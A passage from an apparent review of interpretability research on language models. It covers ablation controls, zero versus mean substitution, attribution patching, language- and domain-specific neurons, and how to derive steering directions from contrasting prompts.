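| Chinese | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.50 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how much switching off each group damages its own category. The off-diagonal cells show the damage to other categories. If the model needs a group for only one category, the group's row has a large value on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. If a row is high throughout, the model uses those neurons for every kind of text. If a column is high throughout, that category is easily disturbed, whichever neurons are switched off. A negative cell means that the group's mask did less damage to that category than the random mask did.

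Armstrong and colleagues summarise the matrix by the mean of the diagonal, the mean of the off-diagonal cells, and the ratio of the first to the second. When the off-diagonal mean is close to zero, a small change in the control can change the ratio greatly. In the invented matrix the means are 1.00 and 0.0067, so the ratio is 150. If the random neurons had done 0.01 nats less harm on each category, every cell would be 0.01 higher and the ratio would be 61. If they had done 0.01 nats more harm, the off-diagonal mean would be slightly negative and the ratio about −300.

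The real figures have the same problem. In the three models that Armstrong and colleagues tested on languages and code, the diagonal means were 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats, and the off-diagonal means were −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006. The paper ignores the minus signs and gives ratios from 37:1 to 595:1. The highest ratio is 16 times the lowest, mostly because its off-diagonal mean is closer to zero. The diagonal means behind the two ratios differ only by a factor of about 1.5.

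*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives another example, using a similar ratio. One group of neurons scored 203 on Wikipedia text and 461 on a set of translated sentences. Switching the group off damaged the target language by 0.265 nats on Wikipedia text and 0.395 nats on the translated sentences, an increase of about half. Damage to other languages rounded to 0.001 nats on both.

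The difference between the two means is much steadier than their ratio. The random mask contributes the same amount to every cell in a column, and each column has equal weight in both means, so this contribution cancels in the difference. In the invented matrix the difference is 0.993 regardless of the random mask's effect. For the three real models it is 1.83, 2.25 and 3.36 nats, so the damage was clearly concentrated on the diagonal.

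### Choosing the neurons for comparison

Random neurons differ from the selected ones in more than selectivity. Neurons specific to Chinese are, by most definitions, very active on Chinese text, while a typical random neuron may be close to zero there. If so, zeroing a thousand Chinese neurons removes much more from the residual stream than zeroing a thousand random ones, which may explain some of the extra damage. The two sets may also lie in different layers. Armstrong and colleagues draw their random neurons from the whole network, but their Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the last layers.

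*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) uses stricter controls. It studies models that judge from recorded speech whether the speaker is cognitively impaired. Masking 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in the language part of the model shifted these judgements substantially more than masking random neurons matched in number and layer. That comparison does not control for how active the neurons are, so the study also compared its eight strongest masks with sets of equally active neurons. The main masks did not change the models' answers about the speaker's gender, which were tested as a check on other abilities.

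A control can also match how far the experimenter moves each neuron from its usual value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* took random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones and shifted each by the same number of standard deviations as its counterpart. Shifting the random neurons did 0.013 nats of damage to the target language on average and the same amount to the others. Shifting the selected neurons did 1.198 nats of damage to the target language and 0.006 to the others, so the size of the shift does not explain the effect.

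These comparisons may not be enough when a mask severely damages the whole model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that after a core of parameters shared between languages was removed, the model's internal states predicted human brain activity less well, but its ability to predict text had also collapsed. The paper suggests removing different amounts to see how the effect grows, and comparing masks that do equal overall harm to language modelling.

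Researchers should also draw the random neurons several times, because a single draw adds noise to every result. Armstrong and colleagues used one random mask per experiment. On 150 mathematical word problems, one of their models solved 30.7% when intact and 36.0% with the random mask, a difference they attribute to sampling variability. With its code neurons masked, the same model solved 18.7%, which is 12.0 points below its intact score and 17.3 points below its score with the random mask. They report the 17.3-point drop and call results relative to this raised baseline conservative, but using that baseline makes the drop look larger.

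### Zero, the mean, or another input's activation

Masking a neuron replaces its activation with another value. If that value is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. This removes the information the neuron carried about the input, but also any constant amount it adds on every input, which later layers may rely on. Using the neuron's mean activation over a reference set of texts keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. A third option, resampling, copies the neuron's activation from a different input, so the value is one the neuron really takes, but it carries information about that other input.

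Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, attribute the harm from ablation to lost information and noise. Any constant substitute loses the same information, but an unusual value also adds noise by pushing the stream outside the range that later layers normally receive. They compared substitutes by ablating a random half of the units in the attention blocks. One substitute, which they proposed, was the value that each unit takes most often (the peak). The table gives the percentage of next tokens that two language models predicted correctly.

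| Substitute | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Peak value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Activation from a random input | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 |

The three constants gave similar results here, as expected, since most attention units are centred on zero. Resampling did far more harm, but it used activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Activations copied from ordinary sentences might do less harm.

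*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the two causes exactly by replacing a component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. A constant contains no information about the input, so any remaining increase in loss comes from losing that information. If random substitute values produce a higher loss, the excess must come from passing misleading values to the later layers, which the paper calls spoofing.

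The choice of replacement value also affects how much of a model appears necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to cut a model down to the components needed for one task. The researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance when they replaced the discarded components with zeros than when they used means. In image classifiers, by contrast, Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more harm than using zero. Their networks used ReLU, so many units probably output zero often and their mean value rarely.

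In gated language models, the result can depend almost entirely on the substitute value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* selected 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting their gate values to zero raised the NLL on English text by 0.011 nats, while setting them to their mean over the six other languages raised it by 1.466 nats. The neurons' average gate value was already close to zero on English text (0.05), but it was 0.69 on the other languages. Zeroing therefore changed little, while using the mean mostly switched the neurons on in a context where they are normally quiet. So the model hardly needs these neurons' usual output to predict English text, but it predicts that text much worse when they output what they would for other languages. This second effect is causal, but it does not show that the model relies on these neurons for English, as the name "English neurons"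 suggests.

This explanation does not account for Spanish. Setting the Spanish neurons to zero caused 0.165 nats of damage, while setting them to their means over the other languages caused 1.843 nats, even though those means averaged −0.01 across the neurons. The average may hide individual neurons whose means are far from zero.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, question whether zero means "off" at all. In their experiments, zeroing the neurons selected by entropy made the models worse at predicting text, but accuracy on a test of logical inference hardly changed. For Vietnamese in Llama 3.1 it went from 80.5% to 79.8%. Using each neuron's 10th percentile, a value lower than 90% of those it takes, brought accuracy down to 77.7%. On a question-answering test the pattern was less regular. The percentages of exactly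 correct answers were:

| Language | Intact | Zero | 10th percentile | Mean for that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 10 | 40 |
| Hindi | 38 | 23 | 37 | 40 |
| Chinese | 56 | 33 | 33 | 10 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing neurons does not significantly degrade performance, but this is inconsistent with the table, where zeroing lowered performance by 9 to 23 points. Their doubt about using zero is still reasonable, because the most harmful substitute was not the same for all three languages. An experiment with a single substitute can therefore easily over- or underestimate what a group contributes.

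### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Unlike activation scores, attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction. One of them, attribution patching, uses the slope of the performance measure F with respect to the activation s:

estimated effect = (substitute value − s) × ∂F/∂s

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all neurons, so they don't have to be switched off one by one. However, the estimate assumes a linear effect, and the true effect may be nonlinear. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the method only to select neurons and then ablates them. It reports that accuracy fell by 2.5% on tasks from other domains and by about ten times as much on tasks from the same domain.

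*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation. The method takes the score the model gives to an output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total the same. In the simplest version, if three neurons contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a score of 10, they receive relevances of 6, 3 and 1. A highly active neuron receives no relevance if its output has no influence on the prediction.

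Le and Li collect each neuron's relevance over many inputs in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and compute the kurtosis of the values in each language:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where R is the relevance on one input, μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half of the inputs has a kurtosis of 1. After rescaling the values within each layer, the researchers select neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language compared with the others.

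This ranking is not well suited to finding necessary neurons. A neuron that contributes steadily to every Vietnamese sentence has low kurtosis and may be missed. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the overall scale of a neuron's relevances, so neurons with tiny contributions can rank high. Le and Li use the ranking only to find candidates and rely on masking to prove necessity.

### Scoring the masks with LangSpec-F1

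To compare methods, Le and Li set the selected neurons of LLaMA2-7B to zero and tested the model on a multiple-choice benchmark in each language. Their score, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities. D is the drop in accuracy on the target language, M is the larger of the drops on the other two languages, and S is the original accuracy on the target language. A gain in accuracy counts as a drop of zero.

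precision = D / (D + M)
recall = D / S
LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original formulas also contain a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They compared their neurons with two groups of the same size, one chosen by activation-probability entropy and the other at random. Accuracies are fractions of 1.

| Selection | Target | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
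|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| Entropy | English | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.0013 |
| Entropy | Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
| Entropy | Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| CRANE | English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE | Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
| CRANE | Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
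| Random | English | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.1270 |
| Random | Vietnamese | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |
| Random | Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |

CRANE's best result is for Vietnamese. Its mask lowers accuracy on Vietnamese from 0.3722 to 0.2233, a drop of 0.1489, and lowers accuracy on English by 0.1062 and on Chinese by 0.0654. Precision is 0.1489 / (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.58 and recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.40, which gives an F1 score of 0.47.

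Precision is 0.5 when the target language and the worst-affected other language lose equally much, so 0.58 indicates only slight selectivity. The random neurons assigned to Chinese reach 0.60. An unselective mask that harmed every language as much as CRANE's mask harms Vietnamese would still score 0.44, so most of the 0.47 reflects how much harm the mask does rather than how well it spares other languages. The mask hardly spares English, where accuracy falls from 0.458 to 0.352. Guessing on four-option questions gives 0.25, so the model loses about half of its advantage over guessing in English and two-thirds of it in Chinese.

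We can also turn the table into a damage matrix, by subtracting the accuracy under each of CRANE's masks from the accuracy under the corresponding random mask. In percentage points, with positive numbers for harm, it is:

| Masked neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| Vietnamese | 9.7 | 4.5 | 13.7 |

The diagonal mean is 6.6 points and the off-diagonal mean is 4.9. Masking the English neurons harms Vietnamese more than English, and masking the Chinese neurons harms Chinese less than random masking does. The Vietnamese column is the highest in every row, which suggests that the model's Vietnamese is easily disturbed. Masking the Vietnamese neurons harms Vietnamese more than masking the other groups does, so there is some selectivity, but it also harms English more than masking the English neurons does.

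Le and Li describe their neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive". The best support for this comes from masking the same Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of the model with further training for conversation. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points on Vietnamese, 2.9 on English and 2.2 on Chinese, which gives a precision of 0.80. Masking the English neurons, however, lowered the chat model's accuracy by 3.1 points on English and 7.0 on Vietnamese.

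In a test of free writing, GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. Masking CRANE's Vietnamese neurons in the original model lowered the grade by 0.2 for Vietnamese and 1.1 for English. The English neurons scored 0.53 on LangSpec-F1 in this test, compared with 0.44 for random neurons.

The entropy-selected neurons had F1 scores near zero because masking them changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in any language, which kept recall close to zero. The Chinese set lowered accuracy only on Chinese and had almost perfect precision, yet it scored 0.0337. It scored below random masking because it did less harm, even though that harm was better targeted.

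Armstrong and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that neurons can activate selectively without being necessary. The scores show that a list of selective neurons can fail a causal test, but not that activation scores always produce such lists. When Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by activation size, switching them off caused damage of several nats. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, replacing the activations of entropy-selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with means over the other languages lowered accuracy on a reading test by 2.75 points in the target language and by 0.07 in the others. The newer model or the use of means instead of zeros could have changed the outcome.

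## Which domains have neurons of their own

Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about which domains have neurons of their own. Armstrong and colleagues sorted neurons by how active they are on each category of text and found separate groups for languages and program code, but none for school subjects. Han, Andreas and colleagues, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answers and found largely separate groups even for tasks in plain English, such as predicting whether an object will float and inferring how a person feels.

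### Languages and program code

Armstrong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons. They used four domains: English, code, Spanish and Chinese. Depending on the model, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons had a domain share above 0.60, the study's threshold for a strong preference.

Masking the top 2% of a category's neurons raised the loss on that category by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, and hardly changed the loss on other categories. A rise of 1.82 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1/6 of the probability it did before, and a rise of 3.37 nats means about 1/29.

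Mistral's average depends heavily on Chinese, where the damage was 8.58 nats. The other three categories average 1.63 nats. The results are therefore weak evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that larger models depend more on such groups. The three models also come from different families and have different training data, so they differ in more than size.

Masking a few neurons does most of the damage. In Mistral, masking 0.5% of all neurons, or 2,293, did 6.09 nats of damage on Chinese. Averaged over categories and models, the 2% mask caused 72% of the greatest damage observed with any mask size. The paper's introduction gives about 94%, which does not match its own results. Damaging English took the largest masks, so the models' English seems to depend on more of the network.

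The Spanish and Chinese neurons are mostly in the last layers, while the English and code neurons are spread evenly across all layers. The last layers prepare the scores for the vocabulary, so some of the Chinese neurons may help produce Chinese characters. That would fit Verma and colleagues' finding that many "language neurons" respond to script.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the separate groups of neurons to the tokens in the training data. Chinese text consists largely of tokens that rarely occur in English, so training on it mostly adjusts neurons that English uses little. Biology and physics texts share most of their vocabulary and therefore adjust the same neurons. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training data. One could do so by training two models on the same texts, using a separate vocabulary for the biology texts in one of them.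 If the explanation is right, only that model should develop a separate group for biology.

### Neurons that all languages share

Models also use some of the same neurons for different languages, and the balance between shared and separate neurons seems to shift as models improve. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which includes far more than feed-forward neurons. They class a neuron as related to a language if deleting it changes the model's output vector by at least a set amount on every sample sentence in that language.

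A neuron is "shared" if it is related to all six languages, and "exclusive" to a language if it is related to that language but not to all six. A neuron related to every language except Swahili therefore counts as exclusive to each of the other five. Each kind makes up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons.

The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and again to Qwen2.5-7B, and other model series showed the same trend. Within groups of similar models, the ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual test scores. However, each group contains only a few models, so a high correlation is easy to get.

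To compare how much the two kinds matter, Chen, Zhao and colleagues deleted each in turn and measured the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the NLL:

importance = (perplexity rise from shared neurons / number of shared neurons) / (perplexity rise from exclusive neurons / number of exclusive neurons)

In the Qwen1.5 models and the first LLaMA, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 models, deleting the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than deleting the exclusive ones. Measuring the damage in perplexity exaggerates this gap. If a model starts at a perplexity of 10, damage of 1 nat raises it by 17 and damage of 5 nats raises it by 1,474, so five times the damage in nats produces 86 times the rise in perplexity.

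The researchers interpret the trend as the emergence of abstract thought independent of any language. Their deletions show only that newer models need the shared neurons to predict text in all six languages. Some of these neurons could be highly active on any input, and Armstrong and colleagues exclude such neurons.

Exclusive neurons still matter in newer models. Further training of only the exclusive neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary documents raised its average score on translated maths problems by 4.0 points, while training equally many random neurons lowered it by 0.6. The growing importance of shared neurons is also compatible with the large damage that Armstrong and colleagues measured, because a language's own neurons can remain important too.

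### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether a group matters outside the category that defined it. They gave the masked models 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Masked neurons | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
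| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy the most in every model, by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points compared with the random mask and by 12.0, 32.0 and 22.7 points compared with the intact models. Masking the English neurons made little difference in Qwen and Mistral, even though the problems are in English.

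Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the code neurons carry mathematical reasoning, but these neurons may just handle numerals. The code sample consists of short Python programs full of digits, brackets and operators, many of which also appear in worked solutions to maths problems. Neurons that handle numerals would therefore count as code neurons under domain share, and a model without them would do badly at arithmetic even if its reasoning were intact. Testing the masked models on logic puzzles without numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

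Llama fits the pattern less well. It also lost 13.3 points relative to the random mask when its English neurons were off, and 10.0 points when its Chinese neurons were off. With 150 problems and a single random mask, a difference of 10 points is only about two standard errors. The paper attributes the Chinese result to the amount of Chinese mathematics that each model presumably saw in training. By that reasoning, Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, should have lost the most, but it lost only 1.3 points.

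### School subjects

The categories in the second half of the study were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 0.60, so by this measure none responded mainly to one subject. In each model, 99% of neurons had a largest share of at most 0.388, compared with 0.25 for a neuron with no preference. Yet a probe could identify a question's subject from the model's internal state with over 85% accuracy.

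Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices for subjects as flat, although their figures show some selectivity. Masking the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a subject lowered accuracy by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 on that subject, depending on the model, and by 0.031 to 0.076 on other subjects. These are probably fractions of 1, which would make the losses 12 to 18 percentage points and 3 to 8 points. The ranges contradict the paper's claim that the ratio of the two losses never exceeds 2.4, because the model that lost 0.031 on other subjects must have lost at least 0.121 on the subject whose neurons were masked, a ratio of at least 3.9.

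Masking the elementary science neurons lowered accuracy in every subject, which accounts for part of the off-diagonal damage. The researchers think these neurons support general English and common sense. They measured subjects in accuracy and languages in nats, so the sizes of the two effects cannot be compared directly. The subject results show less separation than the language results, but they do not rule out neurons that matter more for one subject than for others.

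Domain share can also miss neurons that respond only to rare words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on biological terms, which make up one token in 50 of the biology questions, and 0.1 on everything else. Its mean is 0.158 on biology and 0.1 on each of the other three subjects. Its biology share is therefore 0.158 / 0.458, or 0.34, although the neuron is 30 times as active on biological terms as on other words.

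### Attribution patching, step by step

Han and colleagues studied six larger models, from 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. Eight tasks concern language (such as subject-verb agreement), twenty concern formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), and nine each concern physical and social reasoning. The researchers assigned tasks to domains according to the brain networks thought to handle them in humans, though many of the tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner.

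Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail, so they have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". The researchers kept only the pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly.

The software runs the model on both prompts and records every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. The performance measure F is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". A neuron's attribution is the difference between its activations on the two prompts (original minus alternative), multiplied by the slope of F. This is the attribution-patching estimate from the previous section with the sign reversed, so neurons that support the right answer get positive values.

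Three invented neurons show what this selects.

| Neuron | Activation after "keys" | Activation after "key" | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| R | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

P distinguishes singular from plural and influences the verb. Q distinguishes them even more sharply but has almost no influence on the answer. R is the most active and has as steep a slope as P, but attribution patching attributes no effect to it because it behaves the same way in both versions. The model might still need R to process the sentence. Attribution patching with such pairs therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between two versions of a problem but misses components that both versions use equally.

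The researchers add up each neuron's attributions over all pairs in a task and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals. This is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

### Overlap and ablation across kinds of reasoning

For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity of the two neuron groups. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two groups of equal size, 12.9% means that about 23% of each group is also in the other, and 3.0% means about 6%. Two random groups of this size would share 0.1%. So tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce, but even two tasks in the same domain typically have mostly different neurons.

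A clustering algorithm that used only the overlap between the tasks' neurons produced four clusters that largely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index was 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance. Arithmetic and code tasks shared many neurons, which is consistent with the effect of code neurons on GSM8K.

The ablation test takes neurons chosen on one task and changes their activations while the model does another. For example, the researchers take the neurons for addition, run the model on a question about a Python list, and replace those neurons' activations with their values from a version of the question with a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. This comparison is stricter than one with random neurons, because the neurons from other domains are important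 for their own tasks.

The separation was clearest for language, with a loss of 20.4 points within the domain and under 0.5 outside it. It was weakest for social reasoning, with a loss of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The averages also depend on the substitute value, since activations from the alternative prompt point to the wrong answer. The table compares the losses, in percentage points, from substituting these activations and from substituting zeros in Qwen2.5-32B.

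| Domain | Alternative value: same domain | Alternative value: other domains | Zero: same domain | Zero: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Setting the selected neurons to zero causes much smaller losses, though they are still larger within each domain than outside it. The models can therefore do most of these tasks without those neurons, and much of the original effect comes from feeding in misleading information.

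Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which could produce the same clusters. To check this, the researchers grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures reached an index of only 0.39, and neuron overlap still followed the domains after the researchers controlled for each measure.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer groups do not come from the wording of the tasks alone. The comparison is not decisive, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, and attribution patching has little to measure when the changed detail barely affects a model's output.

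The form of the answers may also confound the results. The researchers record activations just before the answer, where many neurons probably promote particular output tokens. Most arithmetic tasks and many code tasks end in a number, and the similarity checks don't rule out this confound because they compare prompts rather than answers. But answer form can't explain everything, because the formal domain also includes logic problems answered with "yes" or "no".

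### Language units found with a localiser

In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for similar divisions using the localiser, a standard neuroscience experiment for finding the language regions of a person's brain. They gave models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve invented words such as "LUT REE UMLY", then selected the units whose activation was most reliably higher for the sentences. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons.

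Ablating as few as 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks in the ten models tested, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of "fool" after 1% of the units were ablated, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the ablated 1% was chosen at random.

The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. The researchers looked for units for demanding problems by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning units by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Ablating the selected units had the expected specific effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for social reasoning. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and each ability was tested on just one benchmark.

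The two studies disagree about what happens to reasoning when a model loses its language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the model fails at every verbal task because it can no longer understand any question in words. Han and colleagues found that removing the language neurons hardly affected other domains. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the comparisons used to find the units. AlKhamissi and colleagues' localiser compares sentences with invented words, which differ in everything that makes text meaningful, so it can pick out units that the model needs to read any question. Han and colleagues' attribution patching compares words such as "key" and "keys", which differ only in number, so it finds a narrower group. Removing a stream coordinate also disturbs more of the network than removing one neuron, because the coordinate carries contributions from many neurons and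 attention heads.

### Why the two August studies can both be right

Armstrong and colleagues measured how active a neuron is, while Han and colleagues estimated what its activation contributes to an answer. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) compared both approaches in Llama-2-7B, with questions from six school subjects and in six languages. Its attribution method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 16 steps and adds up the slopes at each step. It then gives less weight to neurons that recur across many questions and removes those that promote common words or option letters.

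The researchers either doubled the selected activations or set them to zero. They then divided the average change in the probability of the right answer on related questions by the average change on unrelated ones. A ratio of 1 means no selectivity.

| Selection | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
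| Earlier attribution method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Attribution can therefore find neurons with a selective effect on school subjects where activation size finds none, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. However, attribution alone was not enough, since the earlier method also scored 1.0 on subjects. The comparison also does not directly test domain share, because the activation baseline took the most active neurons without comparing subjects. Since the method selects neurons for each question, some of the effect may belong to single facts rather than to a whole subject. Even with the full method, languages were far more separate than subjects, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues.

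The two August studies also divided their tasks differently. Questions about anatomy and history are about different subjects, but a model may answer both by recalling a fact. Adding numbers and inferring an emotion require different operations. The networks may therefore have separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning but not for different subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) finds that the neurons that predict false answers differ between fields such as science, law and code. It offers two explanations without settling which is right: the model stores each field's knowledge in different neurons, or each field requires its own kind of reasoning.

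Model size is a third difference. The largest model that Armstrong and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, and the smallest in the other study has 24 billion. The mixed results of AlKhamissi and colleagues would fit the idea that kinds of reasoning separate reliably only in larger models. However, the separation did not increase steadily with size between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

The number of masked neurons also matters. When Han and colleagues masked larger groups in Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio of damage within a domain to damage outside it fell from 12.9 with 0.05% of neurons to 4.7 with 1% and 2.6 with 5%. Armstrong and colleagues masked 2%. They report a ratio of 2.4 for school subjects, and their figures give a ratio of at least 3.9 in one model. These ratios are not far from those Han and colleagues found with groups of similar size.

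To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary one difference at a time. Both studies used Qwen2.5 models, so that series would be a natural choice. The questions should combine subject and kind of reasoning in every way, and all answers should be numbers, so that the form of the answer cannot produce the groups. For example, with the alternative version's change in brackets:

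| | Recall | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | How many legs does a spider (an ant) have? | One cell divides every hour, as do its descendants. How many cells are there after three (two) hours? |
| History | How many wives did Henry VIII (Henry VII) have? | A king came to the throne at 20 and reigned for 15 (16) years. How old was he at the end? |

Researchers would select neurons in each model by domain share and by attribution, once with 0.1% of neurons and once with 2%, using the same substitute values and matched random controls throughout. If only attribution finds selective groups for biology and history, the selection method explains the disagreement. If the neurons for calculation in biology overlap more with those for calculation in history than with those for recall in biology, the kind of reasoning matters more than the subject. Groups that separate only in the larger models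 would indicate an effect of model size, and selectivity that appears with 0.1% of neurons and fades with 2% would indicate an effect of the number selected.

The experiment would not explain why separate groups form. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) studies this question by training a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and applying attribution patching at every training step on 14 tasks from the same four domains.

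## Finding the direction behind a behaviour

A model can ask a clarifying question, refuse a request or write formally in any domain, and it may produce such a behaviour through many neurons that also have other functions. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the residual stream. They collect prompts that lead to the behaviour and prompts that don't, record the model's state on each, and subtract one average from the other.

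In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) did this for a harmless habit of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Given 100 everyday requests with some social tension, such as comforting a friend whose father had just died, the model answered 58 and asked a clarifying question for the other 42.

### Labelling the behaviour and collecting prompts

The behaviour must be defined precisely enough for judges to apply the definition to a single response. Jalal-Kamali derived six labels from the responses to an initial 20 requests and then kept them fixed. Six language models, including Llama, labelled every response without being told which model had written it. The final label was the one chosen most often by the five judges that had not written the response.

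The label "derail" covers both clarifying questions and off-task replies. Jalal-Kamali treats all 42 of Llama's derails as clarifying questions. The judges agreed only moderately on requests of this kind, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Random labelling errors put some examples in the wrong set, which brings the two averages closer together but leaves the direction between them the same. Errors that depend on the topic are worse because they change the direction. If the judges were stricter about requests involving grief, for instance, the direction would tilt towards grief.

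Jalal-Kamali sorted the prompts by what the model did. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses matched pairs, about 50 per behaviour. Each pair puts the same prompt into a shared template twice, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed. Matching keeps the topic constant, but the two versions differ in wording, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to ask a question rather than the model's own tendency to ask one. Sorting by outcome avoids this, but the two sets then contain different requests.

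If a behaviour has no obvious counterpart, researchers can subtract the average over all examples, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the examples without the behaviour. Let μ₁ be the average state with the behaviour, μ₀ the average without it, and p the fraction of examples that show it. The overall average is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

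μ₁ − overall average = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

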